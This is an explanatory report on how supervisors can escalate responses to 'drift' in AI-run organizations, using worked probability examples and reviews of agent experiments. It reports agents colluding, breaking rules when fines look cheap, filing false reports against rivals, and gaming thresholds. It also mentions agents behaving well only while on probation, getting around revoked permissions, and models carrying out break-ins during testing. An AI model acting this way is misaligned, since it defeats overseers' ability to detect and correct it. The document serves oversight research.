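*c* < *i*₂*F* × [1 + β*i*₂*u* / (1 − β + β*i*₁)]

Here *i*₁ and *i*₂ are the chances of inspection per period in the two groups, *F* is the fine in the second group, *u* is the chance that a firm passing inspection returns to the first group, and β is how much the firm values the next period relative to this one. Without the two groups, the firm would comply only if *c* were below the expected fine, *i*₂*F*. The part in brackets is the added incentive to comply that comes from wanting to leave the second group.

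Suppose the chance of inspection each quarter is 5% in the first group and 50% in the second, a firm in the second group has a 50% chance of returning to the first after passing an inspection, and β = 0.98. The bracket then comes to about 4.5, so a firm in the second group will comply even if complying costs more than four times the expected fine. The scheme therefore gets more compliance out of a small penalty, but a firm that cares only about money will still break the rules whenever it is in the first group. It spends an average of 20 quarters there and four in the second, so it complies only a sixth of the time.

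Timothy Cason and Lata Gangadharan (2006) tested the model in a laboratory. Participants broke the rules more often when compliance cost more, as predicted, but their behavior changed less sharply than the model implied.

For drift, the two groups are useful even if the threat deters nobody. An organization that has had a confirmed problem is more likely to have another, so a supervisor learns more from each hour spent there. The owner also has a reason to fix problems properly, because close supervision is expensive.

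### Updating the chance of drift

The pyramid moves a firm according to how it behaves toward the regulator. The worked example gives a way of moving it according to the evidence, because each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of drift by a fixed factor:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if drifted ÷ chance if sound)

With the assumed accuracy of each step, the factors are as follows.

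| Evidence | Chance if drifted | Chance if sound | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator raises a flag | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| Indicator stays quiet | 20% | 90% | 0.22 |
| Satisfactory answer to questions | 10% | 60% | 0.17 |
| Unsatisfactory answer | 90% | 40% | 2.25 |
| Audit reports drift | 70% | 2% | 35 |
| Audit is clean | 30% | 98% | 0.31 |

A first flag raises the odds of drift from 1:99 to 8:99, a 7.5% chance, and an independent second flag raises the chance to 39%. That is above the 26.0% threshold for immediate shutdown, but the threshold rises to 47% if the supervisor can order a second audit. With that option, auditing is worth about 13 more per organization than shutting it down immediately.

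Evidence can also move a case down. A clean audit after the first flag leaves a 2.4% chance of drift, just enough to justify another audit. If the indicator raises no flag the following month, the chance falls to about 0.6%, even assuming that 0.1% of sound organizations start drifting each month, and the supervisor can stop.

The table also shows that no two of the reassuring results are enough to offset an audit's finding of drift. A clean audit, a quiet month and a good answer together do outweigh it, and all four results leave the odds of drift at about two-fifths of where they began. An organization with that record needs another look from a different auditor, because one of those results is misleading.

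### Alarms with the same cause

Multiplying the odds twice is valid only if the two flags have separate causes. If one unusual supplier triggers the spending indicator every month, the later flags add no evidence beyond the first.

Suppose that half of the 99 false flags have a lasting, harmless cause of this kind and are certain to recur. The next table shows what happens if the supervisor waits for a second reading of the 107 flagged organizations and acts only on those flagged twice. To keep the comparison simple, the second reading comes soon enough that waiting adds no damage.

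| | Second flags independent | Half of the false flags recur |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted organizations flagged twice | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Sound organizations flagged twice | 9.9 | 54.5 |
| Chance of drift after two flags | 39% | 10.5% |
| Value of shutting them all down | 4,130 | −325 |
| Value of auditing them all once | 3,401 | 2,867 |

Shutting down is the better choice if the flags are independent, but a bad mistake if they are not. Auditing does fairly well either way, so a supervisor who cannot tell should audit. The supervisor can usually find out with less effort than an audit takes, by asking whether the explanation for the first flag would also have produced the second. Two flags are closer to independent when they come from different data, such as a bank's payment records and customers' complaints.

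When one model update triggers flags at fifty firms, those flags amount to roughly one piece of evidence. The stakes are higher than for a flag at a single firm, though, because either all fifty firms have a problem or none does. The supervisor need not audit them all. If each audit has an independent 70% chance of finding real drift, audits of three firms would miss a shared problem less than 3% of the time.

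### When to skip steps

Starting with the cheapest step makes sense only if it can finish before much harm is done. If the $900 million of damage would happen within 30 days instead of a year, each day's delay at a 7.5% chance of drift would cost about $1.6 million. A 20-day exchange of letters would then cost more than three audits. In that case, the supervisor should pause the dangerous activity first and ask questions afterwards. The best step to skip to is usually the strongest one the supervisor can still undo, which need not be closing the organization.

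Irreversible harm affects the choice of response because of its size. Suppose that a drifted organization, perhaps a military unit, could do 100 times the assumed damage. The probability of drift at which immediate shutdown beats an audit then falls from 26.0% to about 0.3%, which is below the assumed base rate of 1%. On those numbers, the supervisor should shut down even an organization that nobody suspects. Such an organization should therefore not start work until limits on its agents make damage on that scale impossible, or until someone can show that drift is much rarer than 1%.

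Some evidence is strong enough to justify skipping several steps. Suppose that 20% of drifted organizations but only 2% of sound ones would sign an answer that the bank's records contradict. A false answer would then raise the chance of drift from 7.5% to about 45%. Another round of questions would be pointless, and an unannounced audit should come next. If agents find a way around a revoked permission, the supervisor can no longer rely on any step that needs their cooperation, including a pause that the organization carries out itself. The supervisor should have banks and cloud providers cut off the agents' access before investigating.

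These exceptions need to be written down beforehand. A supervisor who can skip steps at will can also suddenly shut down an organization it merely dislikes, without the warnings that the earlier steps provide. For each exception, the supervisor should state what evidence justifies it and how soon a second person must review the decision.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission is now moving up such a sequence with Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed the break-ins their models carried out during testing. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

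Since August 2, the Commission has had authority under the EU AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission cannot use its strongest responses in these cases, and the companies have less reason to answer its questions fully. A formal investigation may be the only way to settle the point.

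California took a more direct route. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents, but it also gives the company a reason not to volunteer information. The Commission may have obtained some facts sooner by asking questions, though neither its questions nor the answers are public.

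These events concern how companies test models, not an AI-run organization that has drifted, but they are still a useful guide to how quickly a response escalates. More than two months passed between the first disclosures and the reports of questions, and nearly two more passed before the reported plan to investigate. At the assumed rate of damage, a drifted organization would do about a third of its harm in four months.

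### Narrowing and restoring an agent's permissions

A supervisor can move a case up or down in much smaller steps by changing what individual agents may do. Blycha and colleagues propose a legal and technical system for this. Each AI agent would have an entry in a registry that ties it to an identified person or company. Machine-readable rules attached to the entry would limit the agent's authority, and software would check each act against the rules as it happens. That person or company could also revoke the agent's authority entirely. Blycha and colleagues argue that no responsible director could approve an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority.

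The proposed design has not yet been tested, and a registry would require new law in most places. An owner can already apply the basic idea by setting spending limits on an agent's payment card.

One simple method is to lower the limit as the chance of drift rises, so that the expected loss stays constant. Suppose an agent may normally spend up to $100,000 on a purchase, the loss from a bad purchase is proportional to its size, and the owner is comfortable with this limit at the 1% base rate of drift. The owner then accepts an expected loss of $1,000 per purchase. The table follows an agent at an organization that could not explain a flag. After a clean audit, the owner reviews 50 of its decisions each month with the sampling test described earlier, which drifted organizations pass 27% of the time and sound ones 95%.

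| Stage | Chance of drift | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flag | 1% | $100,000 |
| Unsatisfactory answer to questions | 15.4% | $6,500 |
| Clean audit | 5.3% | $19,000 |
| One month of decisions passes review | 1.6% | $63,000 |
| Second month passes | 0.5% | $100,000 |

The agent returns to its full limit two months after the audit. But its small purchases until then provide no evidence about how it would handle large ones, and an agent that can tell it is on probation may behave well until the limit returns. After restoring the limit, the owner should therefore approve the first few large purchases by hand and compare them with what the agent did before.

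If the remedy was to replace the model or rewrite the agent's instructions, the old record is weak evidence about the new agent. It should start with the same low limits as any new agent, even if its predecessor did well in the audit.

### Closing a case

Regulators disagree about when a case is over. Examiners have often kept a finding open after the bank had fixed the problem, to see whether the fix would last. The OCC and the FDIC say that this inflates the number of open findings and distracts the bank's directors. Guynn and Williams tell Federal Reserve staff to close a finding as soon as the bank has fully fixed the problem, without testing the fix over time. If the fix later fails, staff should issue a new finding or take stronger action. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings* that an inspector general found Federal Reserve staff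 took "several months" to update supervisory marks after banks had resolved the issues.

Closing quickly is reasonable if the supervisor will notice a relapse and can easily reopen the case. More exactly, the worked example suggests closing a case when the chance of drift is too low to justify another audit. After one flag and a clean audit, the chance is 2.4%, so the case should stay open until the next quiet reading. If the organization also failed to explain its flag, the chance is still 5.3% after a clean audit, but one quiet month lowers it to about 1.2%, which is low enough to close the case.

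The Federal Reserve lets examiners rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm a fix if the examiners have judged those auditors effective. At an AI-run organization, the internal auditor may be another copy of the model that caused the problem, so a person or a different company's model should confirm the fix. With a software fix, the supervisor can rerun the decisions that raised the flag under the corrected instructions and see the result the same day, but the rerun covers only situations that have already come up.

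The supervisor's next step after closing a case should depend on why it ended. If the evidence cleared the organization, it deserves some credit for passing. An organization whose chance of drift has fallen to 0.6% would be at 4.4% after another flag, compared with 7.5% for one that nobody had examined. If the audit found a real problem and the owner fixed it, the organization belongs in Harrington's closely watched group. It should have more frequent readings and audits for a fixed period, then return to the ordinary schedule if its record is clean.

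## Testing whether graduated responses work

Calculations can show what a graduated response would achieve under given assumptions, but its success also depends on how AI agents react to questions, fines and suspensions. Nobody appears to have tested a full sequence of steps on AI-run organizations that may have drifted. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. AI agents ran competing firms in a simulated market, and a program warned, fined and suspended firms that seemed to be colluding.

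### A simulated market with two AI-run firms

In each run, two firms sold the same two products. A language model ran each firm and decided every round how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in all. Prices fell as total output rose. The models could not talk to each other, but each saw prices, quantities, profits and market shares from up to 30 past rounds and kept notes on its strategy. Each model had instructions to maximize its firm's long-run profit.

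The setup copies a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with a different cheaper product for each firm. With these costs, two competing firms would each put about 64% of their output into their cheaper product. Lin and colleagues' agents instead divided the market without being told to, so that each firm nearly monopolized one product.

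Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a market without enforcement, one whose agents were instructed not to collude, and one with enforcement. They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six pairings, including each model against itself.

The enforcement program applied fixed thresholds to public market data and looked for four signals, each of which could also have an innocent cause. It did not use a language model.

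| Signal | What the program looks for | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronized moves | Firms change their output in the same direction in the same round | Both are reacting to the same price |
| Little variation | Firms' quantities stay close together for several rounds | Competition has settled into a stable pattern |
| Concentration | One firm sells most of a product | That firm has lower costs |
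| Specialization | A firm makes mostly one product | The other product costs it more to make |

The first response was a public warning without a fine. If the signals continued, the program fined the firm 35% of its profit for the round, then 75% and then 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum fine of $200. The last step was to suspend the firm for a fixed period, such as five rounds, during which it could produce nothing. Warnings also expired. A fined firm could earn a credit after two rounds of improvement and use it to lower its fine. Every round, each firm received a notice with its own status, its competitor's status and advice on how to recover.

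Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the idea behind these steps with a deterrence condition:

*pS* ≥ Δπ

Here *p* is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding. With Lin and colleagues' costs and prices, each firm would earn about $1,440 a round by competing and $1,800 by dividing the market perfectly, so Δπ is about $360. A penalty of one round's full profit would then deter collusion if the chance of incurring it were at least 20%. For a single fine at the lowest rate, the chance would have to be about 56%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose their fines by experiment, not from this formula. They tried a small set of candidate rules in the market, dropped those that failed to reduce severe collusion, retested the best on a second family of models, and fixed the rules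 before the runs they report.

### The results

| | No enforcement | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with only mild signs of collusion | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Average level, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

With the costs Lin and colleagues used, a firm that put more than about 84% of its output into one product would count as colluding severely. Enforcement lowered the average level of collusion in all six pairings. The written prohibition made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it (3.60 versus 2.93).

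The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. Most of the enforcement therefore consisted of warnings and fines, as the enforcement pyramid would predict. But every version of the experiment kept the threat of suspension, so the results cannot show whether the threat mattered.

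### What the experiment leaves open

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to avoid false alarms, even if the program missed some early collusion, but they report no false-alarm rate. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, while only 47 runs ended with more than mild collusion. So in at least 34 runs the program penalized or warned a firm and the run ended with only mild signs. In many of these the warning probably stopped collusion that had already begun, since only 10 of the 90 runs without enforcement ended with such mild signs. In others there may have been little collusion to stop. Running the program silently on firms instructed to compete would have shown how often it flags innocent firms.

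The false-alarm rate also affects deterrence. If the program penalizes competing firms with probability *q*, a firm that stops colluding escapes only part of the expected penalty, and the condition becomes:

(*p* − *q*)*S* ≥ Δπ

If *q* is 10%, a penalty of one round's full profit deters only when *p* is at least 30%. If innocent firms are as likely to be penalized as guilty ones, no penalty deters, however large.

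False alarms were also a smaller problem in this market than they would be for a supervisor looking for drift. Without enforcement, 71% of runs ended in strong or severe collusion. At that base rate, about 95% of flags from the indicator in the worked example would be correct, given its assumed accuracy. At a base rate of 1%, only 7.5% would be. The experiment therefore shows that escalating penalties can reduce a common kind of misconduct, but provides little evidence about whether they can find a rare one without harming many innocent organizations.

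The experiment did not compare the sequence with a single severe penalty, such as immediate suspension at the first signal, which might have reduced collusion just as much. It also did not test the notices without the fines. The notices told firms to diversify, and some of the improvement may have come from that advice.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also judged whether firms still colluded using nearly the same measures that the program penalized, concentration and specialization. They warn that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds. For example, the program grants relief from penalties only if its concentration index is 0.65 or less, so a firm could stay just under that threshold indefinitely while selling about 77% of a product, compared with 64% under competition.

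The agents may also have had little to lose by complying. Lin and colleagues' firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, too much output to keep prices high. By the earlier arithmetic, each would earn about $1,440 a round, roughly what it would earn by competing. Collusion, or drift, would be harder to deter if it were more profitable.

A fine works on an agent that wants profit, but a drifted organization may be pursuing something else, and its owner pays the fine. Audits are mainly meant to find out what the organization is doing. The simulated market had no equivalent, because the program could already see every firm's output.

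### How agents respond to mild and severe penalties

A small, unlikely fine can reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the job of a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest supplier overall charged $2,800. When its instructions included only the rule, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it chose one 34% of the time. When they instead said that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, it chose one every time again.

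Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centers, where parents came late more often after the centers introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, followed the rule regardless of the fine. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials and could be off by about ten points, but the drop for Gemini is much larger. A supervisor should therefore be wary of starting with a small fine. A warning or a question gives an agent no price to weigh against the benefit of breaking the rule.

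The same experiment gives some support for starting with questions. When a user asked a model to double-check its choice, models that had broken the rule often corrected themselves, while those that had followed it kept their choice 80% to 100% of the time. GLM 4.7 Flash did the opposite, tending to abandon correct choices and keep violations. News of enforcement elsewhere also had a large effect on some models. Under a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% when it was told that another company had been fined. A supervisor might therefore deter some violations with almost no extra effort by publishing the outcomes of its cases.

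In 96% of the 6,743 classified violations, the models recommended the uncertified supplier even though their stated reasoning mentioned the regulation. Searching an organization's logs for agents that mention a rule and then break it would therefore be a useful way to find violations, though it would miss the remaining 4%.

Removing an agent's work may not teach it anything. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents chose content to post and competed for karma, the points that decided their ranking. They picked harmful content 63.3% of the time after losing a post, but 34.5% of the time after a round without a removal. The two agents that chose harmful content most often, around 90% of the time, also had posts removed in a quarter or more of rounds, so they probably account for many of the rounds that followed a removal and may explain part of the gap. Comparing each agent with its own earlier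 choices would be more informative. Still, the result gives no evidence that removal worked, even though nine of the ten agents would have earned more karma without their harmful choices.

Under the deterrence condition, a 2% chance of a fine of 50 and a 20% chance of a fine of 5 are equivalent. Wang, Du and colleagues tested whether this holds in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) while training small language models. A scoring program rewarded the models' answers, and the models learned to raise their scores without improving the answers. The researchers then audited a random share of answers with a more accurate scorer and fined those whose original scores were much too high. They kept the expected fine constant and varied how often they audited.

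| Audits | Fine | Answers that judges preferred to those of the model before this training |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% of answers | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% of answers | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones, which barely helped. The severe audits did worse partly because a few huge fines dominated each training update and made learning erratic. That problem is specific to training, so a deployed agent that reads about a penalty in its instructions may respond differently. The audits also did not escalate, so the result supports frequent checks more than it supports graduated responses.

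*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which models a firm screening applicants who sometimes cheat, suggests another reason not to treat frequency and severity as interchangeable. In the model, any combination with the same product of detection probability and penalty deters the same cheats, but the side effects differ. The firm does best with the harshest penalties, while society does best with a mix. A supervisor that bears the expense of audits but not the harm from its mistakes might similarly rely too heavily on severe penalties.

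### Mistaken and malicious accusations

Game theorists have often studied rules under which one violation ends cooperation forever. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of research on shared resources such as fisheries, points out that under such a rule a single false positive causes a permanent collapse, while sanctions that grow with repeated violations leave room to correct the error. Suppose an indicator wrongly flags 10% of sound organizations each month, independently of earlier months, and the supervisor closes any organization at its first flag. After a year, the supervisor would have closed 72% of the sound organizations.

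False accusations can also be deliberate. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots, or shared a fishing lake. Half of the agents were bad actors. Some were told to win at any cost, and others ran on models trained on unrelated bad examples, such as insecure code. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules.

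At first the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the models trained on bad examples filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had told them to, and the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt then had a small model check each report and tried removing agents whose reports failed the check. In one chatbot test, removing those agents worked worse than removing agents at random, because it punished honest mistakes as harshly as lies.

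Their most consistent method gives each agent a reliability score and counts each false report against it more heavily than the last. An agent starts at 0.67. If the first false report counts three times as much as a correct one and the second counts six times as much, the score drops to 0.33 after one false report and 0.17 after two. The platform checks an accusation only when the scores of the agents making it add up to at least 0.67, so a report from one new agent is enough, but agents that have each made one false report need a second such agent to make the same accusation. This method ranked first or second in 11 of 12 tests.

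Ye and Steinhardt did not test a graduated response to violations, because the penalty for the accused was still removal. Unlike Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, they measured both rightful and wrongful removals, using a separate language model to judge whether each agent had broken a rule at any point in the simulation. Their scoring method would also suit a supervisor who receives complaints from an organization's rivals.

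### A sequence that never started

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, designed a system in which AI agents jointly maintain a knowledge base. Its sanctions progress from warnings to limits on activity, suspension of privileges and finally a ban. Agents that seem to be malfunctioning are quarantined instead, which limits their influence without counting as a punishment. Agents with no memory of earlier penalties cannot learn from a suspension, but the system can still prevent them from doing damage.

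Johnson simulated 100 simple programmed agents, including malicious and broken ones, for 500 rounds. In 30 runs of each of two scenarios, no agent reached even the lowest sanction, and turning the sanctions off did not change the results. Johnson's tables list false-positive rates of 3.3% and 6.8% for sanctions, but the same rates appear for the version without sanctions, so they cannot measure wrongful punishment.

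Johnson suggests that the thresholds may have been too lenient, or that the system's other defense, which gives unreliable agents less weight in votes, may have dealt with the bad agents first. A supervisor whose triggers never fire would likewise not know whether drift is absent or the triggers can't detect it.

### Measuring a real scheme

A supervisor should record how many organizations enter each step, how many move to the next one, what the step costs and how long it takes. The table does this for the version of the worked example in which the supervisor questions all 107 flagged organizations and audits those without a satisfactory answer. The numbers are assumptions, and costs are in millions of dollars.

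| Step | Organizations | Of these, drifted | Share that moves to the next step | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 107 | 8 | 44% | 21 |
| Enhanced audit | 47 | 7.2 | 12% | 468 |
| Shutdown | 5.8 | 5.0 | | 583 |

In a real scheme, the supervisor could fill in every column except the number of drifted organizations, but the share of audits that report drift would give some evidence of it. If no organization had drifted, 2% of audits would still report drift, or about one in 47. Six reports in 47 audits would suggest that most of those reports are correct. One report would suggest that drift is very rare or that the audits cannot find it.

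The table also gives the average cost of a false alarm, which is 5. Questioning a sound organization costs 0.2, the 40% chance of an audit adds an average of 4, and the 0.8% chance of a wrongful closure adds an average of 0.8. Flagging a drifted organization gains about 495 on average, after allowing for the chance that the later steps miss it. The scheme therefore breaks even at about 99 false alarms for each drifted organization flagged, while closing every flagged organization breaks even at eight. The example has about twelve false alarms for each drifted organization flagged.

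The supervisor should judge each step by weighing its benefits against its burdens, including those on organizations that turn out to be sound. The share of findings that prove correct is not enough to show whether a scheme works. The capital thresholds for US banks were rarely wrong, but largely because they triggered so late. In one study, only about 17% of SEC comment-letter cases led to an immediate amendment, which does not by itself mean that the letters failed.

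Time is the easiest measure to neglect. In the example, the scheme is worth 3,463 if it takes no time. If a drifted organization does its 900 of damage evenly over a year, each day between the flag and the shutdown reduces that value by about 12, so the benefit would be gone after about 279 days. An eight-month delay, like the one before Silicon Valley Bank failed, would eliminate 87% of it. The supervisor should count open cases as well as closed ones, because an average of closed cases alone leaves out the slowest.

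### Planted test cases

The supervisor can create test cases with known answers to measure how often the scheme catches drift. With the owner's consent, for example, an agent could make a series of payments to an unapproved recipient whose account the supervisor controls. The supervisor could also run a copy of the organization on recorded data, with altered instructions, and send its logs to the auditors as if they were real. The supervisor should hide which cases are planted from the people and software that review flags. One named person should keep a list of the planted cases, so nobody closes a real organization because of a test.

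The supervisor should also plant harmless oddities, such as a legitimate change of supplier, because tests that include only real drift cannot measure the false-alarm rate. Where people review the cases, two reviewers should judge each one without seeing each other's answers. In Johnson's simulation, hiding votes until everyone had voted raised the share of accepted entries that were good from 74% to 83%.

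Some planted cases should go through the whole sequence, because steps that each work fairly well can still miss many cases when combined. In the example, the indicator, the questions and the audit catch 80%, 90% and 70%, respectively, of the drifted organizations that reach them, so the whole sequence catches only about 50%.

Some decisions need only a modest number of tests. If an audit catches 14 of 20 planted cases, its true catch rate is probably between 48% and 85%. That range is too wide to show whether the audit is excellent or mediocre, but all of it is well above 20%, the rate below which an audit isn't worth running in the example. An audit that catches all 20 could still miss up to 14% of such cases.

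The results apply only to the kinds of drift the supervisor thought to plant. Real drift may be subtler, and capable agents may recognize a test and behave differently. The supervisor can reduce these problems by having outsiders design some cases and by basing others on real incidents that were discovered by other means. Whenever a customer or employee exposes a drifted organization that the indicator did not flag, the supervisor should work out why and add a similar case to the tests.

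### Why random audits cannot count missed cases

In the worked example, auditing unflagged organizations at random would rarely find the drifted ones that the indicator misses. Only 2 of the 893 unflagged organizations have drifted, so 50 random audits would include an average of 50 × 2/893 = 0.11 drifted organizations. Since an audit detects drift 70% of the time, the supervisor would find an average of 0.08 drifted organizations per round of 50 audits, or one in about thirteen rounds. Each round would cost 500.

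Some of the audits would also be wrong. At a 2% error rate, 50 audits of sound organizations would produce one false finding of drift on average. If the supervisor got a single finding, it would have about a 93% chance of being false.

Finding nothing would be almost as uninformative. Fifty clean results would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with as many as 74 drifted organizations among the 893. The indicator has flagged 8, so it could be catching almost every drifted organization or only about one in ten, and the audits would not show which. The supervisor would need about 640 audits, at a cost of 6,400, to find one missed case on average.

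Choosing organizations just below the trigger works better than choosing them at random. If indicator scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, the 50 unflagged organizations with the highest scores include about 0.6 drifted ones. Auditing those 50 would find five times as many drifted organizations as random selection, but still only 0.4 on average.

The supervisor can also check whether unusually many organizations score just below the trigger, which would suggest that some are avoiding it on purpose. Wang and colleagues borrowed this test from research on taxpayers, who tend to report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. When their audits targeted answers above a fixed threshold, they found 3.7% more answers just below it than expected, compared with 0.1% more when audits were random. The difference could be due to chance, so it is only an early sign that models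 learn to stay below the threshold.

Random audits can still reveal a widespread problem. If 10% of unflagged organizations had drifted, 50 audits would find three or four. Organizations also can't avoid random audits by staying below a threshold. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, random audits improved answers about as much per audit as targeted ones. But estimating how many drifted organizations the indicator misses takes far fewer resources with planted cases.

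### Comparing different sequences

The most useful experiment not yet run would compare a sequence of steps with a single severe penalty when most organizations are sound. Researchers could adapt Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market by instructing most firms to compete and a few to collude, then counting wrongful penalties as well as rightful ones.

A supervisor could run a smaller comparison on real cases by randomly choosing half of the flagged organizations to question first and auditing the other half immediately. With 107 organizations, each group would include about four drifted ones, far too few to compare how many each method catches. But the roughly 50 sound organizations in each group would show how much each method costs them and how long it takes.

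Planted cases could measure how much a first question helps a drifted organization hide the evidence. If asking first cut the audit's catch rate from 70% to 20%, about 16 planted cases in each group would usually reveal the drop. About 31 in each group could detect a fall to 34%, the break-even point for a supervisor who can run only 40 audits. If the supervisor has enough auditors for every flag, the break-even point is about 66%. Distinguishing that from 70% would take more than 2,000 planted cases in each group, which is feasible only in simulation.
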